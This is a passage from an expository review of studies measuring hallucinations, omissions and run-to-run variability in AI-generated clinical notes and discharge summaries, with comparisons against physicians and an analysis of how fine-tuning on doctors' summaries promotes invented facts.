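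The researchers had a model write notes from 100 anonymised transcripts and a judge model check each claim. When told to flag anything that nobody had stated outright, the judge marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. They then told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it reference material on diseases and drug names. The average fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

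The first judge was easy to improve on. It rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. In the one note broken down claim by claim, the second judge accepted ten claims that the first had rejected, and five of them differed from the transcript only in terminology. Few people would defend flagging those five, so the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% overstates how much the argument about inference matters. The match with the human annotators is also weaker than it looks, because only averages were compared, and two reviewers can each flag a tenth of the claims without agreeing on a single one.

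The authors publish as Augnito Research and don't name the model that wrote the notes, so it's unclear whether they were testing their own product.

Their sample note shows both sides of the dispute. The patient has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders tests, but doesn't name a diagnosis. The note's assessment reads "Peptic ulcer disease", which is a sensible guess and quite possibly the doctor's own. The note also specifies a treatment without penicillin if the tests find a bacterial infection. Nobody said this aloud, but it follows from the patient's allergy and could protect him.

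The assessment states the diagnosis without "suspected" or "likely", although the tests haven't been done. Someone who opens the chart a year later will probably assume that a doctor made the diagnosis. The note also gives the patient a smoking history of 15 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking), although he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The judge accepted "in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

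In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025), a co-author of Moramarco's study, proposes a test that fits these cases. He would count as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if it is literally true. He leaves open how to treat inferences that are likely but not certain, a problem Moramarco's reviewers had already encountered. In 18 instances, a note recorded a symptom as fact when it had only been mentioned, such as tingling hands that the doctor brought up and the patient never confirmed.

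A scale can handle such cases better than a yes-or-no label. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from another scribe company, separates reasonable inferences from questionable ones, and both from claims that are unmentioned or contradicted. It grades severity separately. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would confidently make it from the transcript alone. Abridge's example is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about metformin and blood sugar monitoring. Even this inference could be wrong, because doctors also prescribe metformin to people whose blood sugar is raised but below the threshold for diabetes. The company concedes that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

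The dispute affects Asgari's 1.47% less than the literal judge's 35.2%. Her group applied a strict rule, and one doctor labelled an assessment as a minor fabrication while describing it as "not explicitly mentioned but accurate". But counting all 20 causality errors as acceptable inferences would only lower the rate to 1.32%. The model had been prompted to add nothing that wasn't in the transcript, so it probably made fewer debatable inferences.

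A hedged sentence can still mislead. The prompts asked for notes in the doctor's voice, so the next reader of "possibly stress related" would think the doctor had considered stress as a cause of the chest pain. For the stomach patient, the status labels in Experiment 8 would have helped. "Peptic ulcer disease: suspected, tests pending" keeps the inference and shows that nobody has confirmed it.

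## Emergency and discharge summaries compared with the chart and with clinicians' own

A model that summarises a hospital visit works from notes in which clinicians have already condensed and interpreted what happened. The simplest test is to check the summary against those notes. A more informative test has the same reviewers also check a clinician's summary of the same patient.

### A hundred emergency visits

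In the simpler test, Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100 visits by adults sent home from the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between 2012 and 2023. For each visit, they had the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summarise a single clinician's note of about 800 words. They set the temperature to zero and instructed the models to add nothing that wasn't in the note. Two trainee emergency doctors independently checked each summary against the note, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements.

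The reviewers recorded an inaccuracy when the summary contradicted correct information in the note, and a hallucination when the summary stated something for which the note had no correct version. Both are confabulations in the broad sense.

| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |
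| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 contradicted the note much less often than the older model did. It omitted information almost as often, though its summaries were more than a third shorter.

GPT-4's omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the complaint (10%). It left out a heart murmur in one summary and a cut in another. Its few inaccuracies were most common in the plan, and most of its hallucinations were in the plan or in the account of other events during the visit. Of the 48 hallucinations, 27 concerned what should happen next, such as specialist appointments that nobody had arranged or advice about when to return. Williams and colleagues note that these instructions often suited the patient's condition. That makes the invented general advice less worrying, but not the invented appointments, because a patient may wait for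 a rheumatology appointment when nobody has made the referral.

Another 15 hallucinations occurred because UCSF's privacy software had blanked out parts of the notes to remove identifying details, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. In the most dangerous error in the study, it filled a blank with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient whose actual diagnosis was migraine. A hospital that used its own unredacted notes would avoid these particular errors, although those notes have gaps too, such as unfinished sentences and empty template fields.

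When the researchers excluded the filled-in blanks and the invented follow-up instructions and return advice, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Excluding the blanks seems fair, but excluding the instructions is more generous because the next doctor would assume the patient had received them.

A senior emergency physician scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was only 0.57, and hallucinations scored lower (0.42) than omissions (0.67) or inaccuracies (0.70). But a hospital can't learn much about the worst errors from a mean over about 120, many of them trivial. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could have caused permanent harm. One was the invented stroke. The other two were omissions: GPT-4 left out an emergency stroke alert for one patient and an eye pressure measurement for another. Two serious omissions in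 100 summaries would be a lot for a department that sends home a hundred people a day, unless doctors caught them when reviewing the drafts.

### Why a human baseline matters

Two-thirds of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, but the study had no summaries by doctors to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was worse than a doctor. Doctors also leave things out and get things wrong. If the same reviewers had found errors in 60% of doctors' summaries, switching to GPT-4 would have raised the share with errors by about 7 percentage points, whereas if they had found errors in 20%, the increase would have been about 47 points.

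Clinicians' error rates from one study are not a suitable baseline for a model tested in another. GPT-4's emergency summaries averaged about 1.2 errors each, while reviewers in a separate UCSF study found an average of 1.8 in discharge narratives written by physicians. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4 was more accurate, because the physicians were summarising hospital stays of several days from many notes, and different people counted the errors. When the same reviewers check both versions of the same case, their strictness at least affects both error counts.

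Even then, the comparison can be unfair to the doctor, who knows things that aren't in the notes. In the MIMIC-III study by Dua and colleagues, where most facts in the doctors' discharge summaries had no identified support in the earlier notes, the same was true of only about 35% of the facts in the models' summaries. Counting every such fact as a confabulation would make the doctors look much less reliable than the models. (The doctors' unsupported facts also cause trouble when developers use the summaries as training data.)

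The comparison also depends on which doctor's summaries are used. A summary written at the end of a busy shift is a lower standard than one written for a study, but it may better represent what the model would replace.

### A hundred hospital stays, each summarised twice

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), the separate UCSF study, also had Williams as first author. It used discharge narratives that physicians had written in the course of their work. The researchers randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days from 2019 to 2022 and gave GPT-4 Turbo all the notes from each stay except those about the discharge. They again set the temperature to zero.

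Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed the narratives without being told who had written each one. They included hospital doctors, who usually write these narratives, and primary care and nursing facility doctors, who often receive them. Two hospital doctors checked each pair for errors against the full notes, and a third person merged the duplicates.

| Mean errors per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
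|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions account for 0.89 of the model's 1.09 extra errors. The physicians' summaries had slightly more hallucinations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the hallucinations may also have been true details that nobody had written down earlier.

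The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, yet the reviewers had no clear preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the overall quality of its narratives 3.67 and that of the physicians' 3.77. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing puts the physicians' true advantage between −0.05 and 0.25, so any difference in perceived quality was probably small. The reviewers found the model less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13) but more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent. Concision and coherence seem to have offset the missing facts in the overall ratings, which is a reason to be wary of studies that report only ratings or preferences.

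*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) describes a study at NYU Langone Health in New York that asked trainee doctors with limited time to improve hospital courses drafted by either a model or a physician. They edited the model's drafts less. However, *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the drafts that originated with the model. Doctors may not realise that a draft needs checking when it reads well.

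In the UCSF discharge study, the model's errors were about as dangerous on average as the physicians', scoring 1.35 and 1.34 on the scale from 0 to 7. But the model made more errors, and the reviewers rated its narratives as more harmful overall (0.84 against 0.36). Both overall scores are below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience. The model made six errors that could cause permanent harm and the physicians made five. Ten of these eleven errors were omissions.

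These results apply to short stays on general medical wards. The researchers excluded any stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, and a month-long stay with several changes of team would probably be harder for both the model and the physicians to summarise. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because the physicians used more abbreviations and their narratives contained more blanked-out text.

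### Simulated primary care records

The model had the opposite weakness on general practice records in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025). Seven GPs wrote 70 fictional records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. For each record, GPT-4 and a GP who hadn't written it were both asked to summarise the important points in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three other GPs then rated both summaries with the record in front of them, giving 210 ratings for GPT-4's summaries and 210 for the GPs'.

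The raters agreed in 91.9% of ratings that the GPs' summaries contained no superfluous information, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4's. But they judged GPT-4 less likely to omit something important, and they were more willing to use its summaries without edits. Overall, they rated the GPs' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00, though GPT-4's summary had the higher average for 25 of the 70 records.

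Accuracy was about the same, with raters identifying 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the GPs'. They labelled only one of these a hallucination, GPT-4's statement that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened. Asgari's group would probably call this a causality error.

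The raters weren't supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly 89.8% of the time. They were the GPs who had written the records and the competing summaries, and all were co-authors of the paper. Any loyalty to their colleagues could explain the gap of 0.39 points in the overall score, but is much less likely to explain the gap of 51 percentage points on superfluous information.

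The GPs also had more time than they would in a surgery. They took a median of just over seven minutes to read a record before writing anything, and a standard UK GP appointment lasts ten minutes. In practice, a GP's alternative to GPT-4's summary might be a quick look at the last two entries.

### Comparisons from 2026

Three comparisons published in 2026 used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which are newer than the models above but were no longer current when the papers appeared. The models seem to do better in these comparisons, but each has a weakness in how the reviewers judged accuracy.

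Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied the "one-liner", the sentence with which an emergency doctor sums up a patient's history and current complaint. GPT-4o wrote one for each of 99 UCSF visits, using notes from the patient's previous admission. Emergency physicians rated these and the one-liners in the original charts, but weren't told who had written which. GPT-4o's one-liners scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.40 for those from the charts, and also scored higher for completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21).

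The doctors had written their one-liners after meeting the patient, while the reviewers saw only the main complaint, basic details and the old notes. Anything a doctor had learnt at the bedside could therefore look invented. One reviewer rejected a one-liner because "she's not actually on oxygen", but the notes couldn't show whether she was on oxygen that day. The researchers tried to reduce the problem by dropping 12 cases in which the doctor and the model had been given different main complaints. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's remaining advantage is probably an upper bound. The preferences were also closer than the scores suggest. Reviewers preferred GPT-4o's one-liner 50 times and the doctor's 38 times, with 11 ties.

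*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o tool built into the record system of a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. Two clinicians, blinded to authorship, rated each of 292 pairs of discharge summaries. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the model and the physicians. The model's summaries were more concise, averaging 124 words against 204, but less complete. Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'.

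Mehri's reviewers reported no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence because they didn't have access to the full record. They could notice a claim that was implausible or that contradicted the other summary, but they would probably miss an invented detail that sounded reasonable. For the same reason, their nearly identical scores for correctness partly measure how believable the summaries were. They could more easily spot a missing diagnosis or plan. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those lacked important parts of the clinical course.

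Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, compared unedited GPT-4.1 drafts with physicians' reports for 120 patients at a Spanish hospital. Ten outside primary care doctors gave the drafts 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30. But the doctors knew from the labels which reports were GPT-4.1 drafts, and several of the authors work for the company that helped develop the tool.

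Physicians scored higher than the tool only on allergies, with 2.69 out of 3 against 2.46. The tool tended to use stock wording that didn't make clear whether anyone had confirmed that the patient had no allergies. A reader could take this wording to mean that penicillin was safe to prescribe. Any bias the labels created in favour of the tool's drafts presumably applied to allergies too, so the allergy result may be more informative than the overall score.

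*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares records for patients with acute poisoning and includes a newer model, GPT-5.1. However, its scoring form covers differential diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, so it tests clinical judgement as well as summarising. The study also counts an examination finding that contradicts the chart as a fabrication, whereas Williams and colleagues would call it an inaccuracy.

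### Whether models and clinicians make the same errors

Neither the models nor the clinicians consistently omit more. GPT-4 Turbo left out more than the physicians did in San Francisco, and GPT-4o's summaries in Groningen were shorter and less complete than the physicians'. With the simulated GP records, GPT-4 left out less than the clinicians but included more that the raters didn't want. There seems to be a trade-off between omitting information and including too much, which depends on the length of the source and the instructions, so a hospital might be able to shift the balance by changing the prompt. Better models may also reduce the trade-off, since GPT-4 wrote much shorter emergency summaries than GPT-3.5-turbo without omitting more.

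In the discharge study, summaries by models and clinicians contained similar numbers of unsupported statements, but probably for different reasons. A physician may have learnt the fact outside the chart or misremembered it. A model has probably drawn an inference or written what such documents usually contain, which would explain the standard return advice and the stock phrases about allergies. Reviewers who count both as hallucinations are combining problems that need different remedies, since the physician could record where the information came from, while the model's sentence may need to be deleted.

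Mistakes about time were a particular problem for GPT-4o. When Golchini and colleagues first asked it for one-liners without examples, it presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. Adding three doctors' one-liners from similar cases to the prompt greatly reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Doctors weren't always better, though. One reviewer preferred GPT-4o's version because it "actually gets the date right".

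Some errors appeared in both versions. In one of Golchini's cases, both the doctor and GPT-4o recorded that the patient had a clot in one of the large veins that drain the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot, but the reviewer found no sign of it in the final MRI report. A comparison of error counts would show no difference between the two summaries on this point. A doctor checking the model's draft might well miss such a mistake, having already come to the same wrong conclusion from the same chart.

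## Training on clinicians' summaries can teach a model to invent

Developers often train models on summaries that doctors wrote in the course of their work. Dua and colleagues found that most facts in such summaries may have no clear support in the earlier notes, because doctors have other sources. A model trained to produce the same sentences from the notes alone learns to state facts without evidence.

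### How imitation leads to invention

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Here each example pairs a source $x$ with a doctor's summary, whose tokens are $y_1, y_2, \dots$ Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the next token in the doctor's summary, whether or not the source supports that token.

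Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, give an example from MIMIC-III. A doctor wrote that a coughing patient had received two kinds of Robitussin cough medicine, one with codeine. The closest matching passage in the notes mentioned an occasional cough but neither medicine.

Suppose there are 100 patients like this, and the doctors' summaries mention a cough medicine for 30 of them, although the notes never do. The model can't predict which 30. If we treat the mention as a single choice, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives it a probability of 30%. A model that gave it 1% would have a loss of 1.39, so training would push that model towards inventing more. At a temperature of 1, the trained model would add a cough medicine to the summaries of about 30 in every 100 new patients, more or less at random. At temperature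 zero it would add the medicine to none of them, but if the doctors had mentioned it for 60 patients, the model would add it to every summary.

The study's results look much like this. About 40% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in the doctors' hospital courses could not be found in the notes. When the researchers trained Longformer, an older model built for long documents, on these hospital courses, 36.8% of the medical terms in its summaries were unsupported.

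Researchers have found a related problem in models that answer factual questions without a source. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and invented more answers as they learned them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the invented answers tended to resemble those in training examples that were beyond the model's knowledge. This supports the idea that the model is imitating what it was trained on.

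Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation: new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. They taught small models facts about invented entities. When the entities had realistic names, the models began to get facts about real entities wrong. When the names were random strings of characters, the models showed almost no damage, even after learning a million new facts. Simple imitation should have caused similar damage in both cases.

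Interference is a less natural explanation for confabulation in summaries, because the model has the notes in its input and doesn't need to recall whether a patient took Robitussin. Interference could still contribute, since the model also draws on stored medical knowledge when it summarises.

### Cleaning the training examples

According to the thesis *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), almost every doctor's hospital course contains something unsupported, so discarding the bad examples would leave little to train on. Adams's group had therefore tried rewriting the doctors' sentences. They took sentences that the notes supported, corrupted them by swapping medical terms and deleting words, and trained a second model to restore them from the matching notes. They then used this model to rewrite the 59% of sentences that had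 failed their test for support.

Longformer's rate of unsupported terms fell from 36.8% to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on how the researchers chose among the rewrites. Discarding the worst examples reduced it only to 18.4%. A clinician compared summaries for ten patients and scored consistency with the source at 3.5 out of 5, up from 1.5, but coherence at 2.7, down from 3.5.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested the same idea on large language models, with people doing the cleaning. The models had to turn a hospital course into plain take-home instructions for the patient. Two final-year medical students labelled 100 sets of doctor-written instructions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and found 286 confabulations. Only 15 contradicted the hospital course, while the other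 271 added details it didn't mention, such as diagnoses, drugs or dates.

As in Dua's study, most of these additions probably weren't mistakes, so the total can't fairly be compared with the 114 confabulations the students found in 100 summaries by models. Those summaries also covered only 20 patients, with five each.

The researchers removed or replaced every confabulation the students had labelled in the doctors' instructions. To test the effect of the training data, they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, on either the original 100 examples or the cleaned ones. They also put five examples in GPT-4's prompt for it to imitate, without changing the model itself.

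| Model and examples | Confabulations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples cut Llama's confabulations by 40% without making it leave out more. Most of the improvement came from fewer additions. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, while contradictions went from 3 to 4. We would expect this if the model had been copying the doctors' habit of adding facts.

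However, each figure comes from only 20 summaries. By a rough calculation that ignores the pairing, the true change for Llama could be anywhere from a fall of 2.4 confabulations per summary to a rise of 0.3. The labels were also uncertain, since the two students agreed on only 54% of the confabulations in the doctors' instructions before discussing their differences. The result is believable mainly because it is consistent with the much larger effect in the 2022 study.

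For GPT-4, the researchers themselves call the difference marginal. It did about as well without any examples as with cleaned ones.

As in Dua's study, ROUGE-L was a poor guide to the quality of summaries. A Longformer model trained on 80,140 of the doctors' instructions scored 29.9, against 21.5 for GPT-4 without examples. But the students rated GPT-4's summaries higher than those of a Longformer trained on a smaller set, both for consistency with the source and on every other criterion.

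### Training on corrected drafts

Hegselmann's students spent about 30 hours each labelling the doctors' 100 summaries by hand, plus six hours resolving disagreements. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand labelling with software and did not use the doctors' summaries as examples. They used the same task and mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024.

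The method begins with a draft by the model, which a detector checks against the hospital course. The researchers tried two detectors. MedCat, a program that recognises medical terms, flags concepts in the draft that have no match in the source. The alternative is a language model prompted to mark unsupported or contradicted passages, using a list of eleven error types. (Asgari's group used four.)

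The summarising model then receives the source and the marked draft, with instructions to delete or correct each marked passage unless it is accurate, and to add important facts that the draft left out. The detector checks the new version, and this repeats until the detector finds nothing more or a fixed limit is reached. If Mr Reed's draft reported a normal leg ultrasound that he never had, the revision should remove it.

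A hospital could run this cycle on every summary, at the cost of several extra calls to the model. The researchers also used it to create training data, by pairing each original draft $y^-$ with its revision $y^+$ and labelling the revision as the better one. They trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which in its standard form minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

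Here $p_0$ is the probability under the model before this training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to that starting point, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revision becomes more probable relative to the draft. Since the model wrote both versions from the source, neither contains anything that only the doctor knew. (Preference training on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy, but these pairs don't involve a user's opinion.)

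Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the confabulations:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications | Other unsupported statements | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11 | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' instructions | 34 | 16 | 7 | 57 |
| Drafts revised with the prompted detector | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
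| Preference training with MedCat | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the doctors' instructions nearly doubled the total, and additions account for the entire increase. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11. Fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5 and coherence from 3.83 to 4.43, but consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03.

Preference training cut the total to 15, about half the untrained figure. The difference between 15 and the 22 for revised drafts could easily be due to chance. The researchers also reported each method's result with the detector that gave the best one, which tends to make both methods look better than they are.

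Contradictions made up 8 of the 15 remaining errors, the same number as before training. The revisions probably did correct contradictions, since only one remained when the researchers used MedCat to revise drafts directly. Perhaps a model can learn a general habit of leaving out unsupported procedures, but to get a dose right it has to read the chart correctly each time.

The preference-trained model's summaries scored slightly lower than the revised drafts for fluency (4.05 against 4.53) and coherence (4.28 against 4.48), and about the same for relevance. They were at least as good as the untrained model's summaries on every measure.

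MedCat worked surprisingly well as a teacher. When Hegselmann's group tested it on summaries written by models, MedCat found only 20% of the labelled confabulations, and only 3% of the passages it flagged were confabulations. The revision step may have filtered out many false alarms, since the model could keep a flagged passage if the source supported it. Averaging over many pairs may also have helped, but the paper doesn't say how many there were.

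### The wrong side of the brain

A study from the Charité hospital in Berlin shows how fine-tuned models can fail on short, highly standardised reports. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 1,900 German reports on mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. Each report has detailed findings followed by a short conclusion. The models then wrote conclusions for another 100 reports from the findings alone.

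Radiologists checked summaries from the four best models, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, BioMistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a confabulation. Of all the confabulations, 45% gave the wrong side and 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. Changing a single word in the conclusion can turn a left-sided stroke into a right-sided one, which is a serious error.

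These rates probably understate how often the summaries were wrong. When a summary named the reopened vessel, it was completely correct only 59% to 64% of the time, although some of the rest were merely incomplete. In one case the models omitted a bleed during the procedure and reported that there were no complications.

The study doesn't show that the doctors' conclusions caused these errors, because the researchers didn't test the models without fine-tuning. They suggest that the models mixed up terms for sides and vessels because such terms recur often in the reports. That seems plausible, since a wrong side is usually a contradiction, and training on the doctors' instructions in the 2026 study didn't increase contradictions. But the researchers say that some of the training conclusions were incomplete. In 17 of the 100 test reports, the findings gave no score for how well blood flow had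 returned, although the doctors' conclusions use one. If the training reports were similar, several hundred of them may have taught the models to supply a score that was missing from the findings.

### Small open models and large commercial ones

These results apply most directly to hospitals that fine-tune an open model on their own old summaries, as many might want to do for privacy. Llama 2 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, also confabulated more after training on uncleaned examples, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

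A hospital that uses a commercial model usually prompts it without training it further. Its doctors' summaries can then affect the output only as examples in the prompt, and the effect on GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. Examples can also help. Golchini's group used doctors' one-liners as examples to reduce GPT-4o's mistakes about time. The companies that make commercial models and scribes may have trained on clinicians' notes, but they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell.

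Models without this training also confabulate, even large ones. In the 2026 study, clinicians counted 36 confabulations in the summaries of GPT-5, a large commercial model from 2025, compared with 29 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and 15 for the even smaller Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5's summaries scored much higher than Llama's for relevance (4.08 against 3.23), so they may have contained more facts and thus more chances for error. Only one clinician checked Gemma's summaries, while two checked the others.

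Comparing counts between the studies would be even riskier. Hegselmann's students found 9 confabulations in 20 summaries by GPT-4. The 2026 study, which appears to have used the same 20 patients, found them four times as often in summaries by GPT-5. Different prompts and stricter reviewers are a more likely explanation for much of that gap than a decline in the model.

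## The same consultation written up several times

A doctor who asks for a note once sees only one of the notes that the model could have written. If the others differ only in wording, this hardly matters, but if a drug allergy appears in some and not in others, whether it reaches the patient's record depends on chance. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, reviewed 89 studies from 2022 and 2023 and found that 34 reported unstable output, with answers changing between runs, as a limitation. The 2024 JAMA demonstration showed the same problem in summaries of discharge documents. To measure how much the facts change, someone has to request the same note several times and check every version.

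### Fourteen consultations, three notes each

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write up each of 14 simulated outpatient visits three times. Trained actors played patients with conditions from gastroenteritis to colon cancer. Professionals transcribed the recordings, so speech recognition errors couldn't affect the notes. Each time, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the transcript and a one-line instruction to write a SOAP note. Two raters compared each of the 42 notes with a checklist of facts that the researchers thought it should contain.

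The average was 23.6 errors per case, which seems to mean per note, because the lowest and highest figures for a single case, 5.7 and 64.7, look like averages over three notes. Omissions made up 86% of the errors, additions 10.5% and incorrect facts 3.2%. That comes to roughly 20 omissions and three confabulations in an average note, far more than the 3.8 and 0.42 that Asgari's group found. The one-line instruction probably explains part of the gap, since it didn't specify how much detail to include.

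Some of the errors were serious. One note described a patient's weight loss as intentional, although nobody had discussed the reason for it. Another reported that a patient with heart failure wasn't taking their medication properly, but nobody had mentioned this. In the pneumonia case, the doctor recommended admission to hospital, but a note recorded the decision as postponed.

On average, 53% of the checklist facts were correct in all three notes, ranging from 22% to 79% across cases. Nearly 30% were correct in only one or two notes. The remaining 17% or so must have been missing or wrong in every note.

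Kernberg and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't make the same errors repeatedly, so doctors can't predict where to look. Their figures only partly support this. On a checklist of 100 facts, their percentages would mean that 53 are right in all three notes, 30 in one or two, and 17 in none. If the 30 divide evenly between one note and two, an average note fails on 32 facts, including the 17 that every note fails on. About half of its failures would therefore appear in every version. (The paper doesn't say how the 30 divide, but the share would be between 46% and 63% for any split.) A doctor who compared the three notes would notice the facts that differ between them, but could easily miss the 17 that are right in none.

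The notes were most accurate in the objective section, which contains vital signs, examination findings and test results. A median of 87% of facts were correct in that section, compared with 64% in the history of the complaint and 67% in the assessment and plan. The plan also varied most from case to case. This may be because a blood pressure is a single number that someone reads out, while a plan often emerges over several minutes of conversation.

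Accuracy, measured here as the share of facts correct in all three notes, tended to be lower when transcripts or checklists were longer. Both results had a P value of .05, which is borderline because the researchers had set the threshold for significance at below .05. With 14 cases, that corresponds to a correlation of about −0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.83 to zero, so length could explain much of the difference between cases or almost none of it. Long visits also tend to be complicated, and experiments that deliberately vary the length of a chart can separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

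A more basic problem is that the researchers opened a new chat for each patient but made all three requests for that patient in the same chat, so ChatGPT-4's input for the second note included the first. The model could have copied its earlier wording and mistakes, which would have made the notes more alike. But people who repeat a request are often unhappy with the first answer, so the model may instead have changed something in response. Strictly speaking, the study didn't measure repeatability, and it's not clear whether three separate chats would have given a figure above or below 53%.

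ChatGPT users also couldn't set the temperature, so some of the variation came from random sampling. A doctor using the same product would have had the same difficulty.

### Twelve models, ten notes each

Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, tried to remove randomness from the models' output. They took 112 transcripts of role-played consultations from the public dataset aci-bench and had each of 12 models write ten notes per transcript, 13,440 in all. They sent the requests through programming interfaces, presumably each one separately, and set the temperature to zero. Where the service allowed it, they also restricted the model to the single most probable token at each step. Their prompt was more detailed than Kernberg's and listed the headings the note could use.

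Their strictest measure, the *consistency rate*, is the percentage of pairs of notes that match character for character:

$$CR = \frac{\text{number of identical pairs}}{k(k-1)/2}\times 100,$$

where $k$ is the number of notes. Ten notes make 45 pairs. If nine notes are identical and one is different, the nine make 36 matching pairs, and the consistency rate is 36/45, or 80%. If eight are identical and the other two differ from everything else, it falls to 28/45, or 62%. The measure is harsh, since one extra comma in one of ten notes costs 20 points.

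The researchers also used BERTScore to compare the meaning of the ten notes with one another, and then to compare each note with one that an expert had written. These are the medians over the transcripts for seven of the models:

| Model | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |
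| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 98.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 96.9% | 86.5% |

For at least half of the transcripts, no two of GPT-4o's ten notes were identical. Yet the similarity between runs was above 96% for every model, and Carandang and colleagues conclude that all the models were stable.

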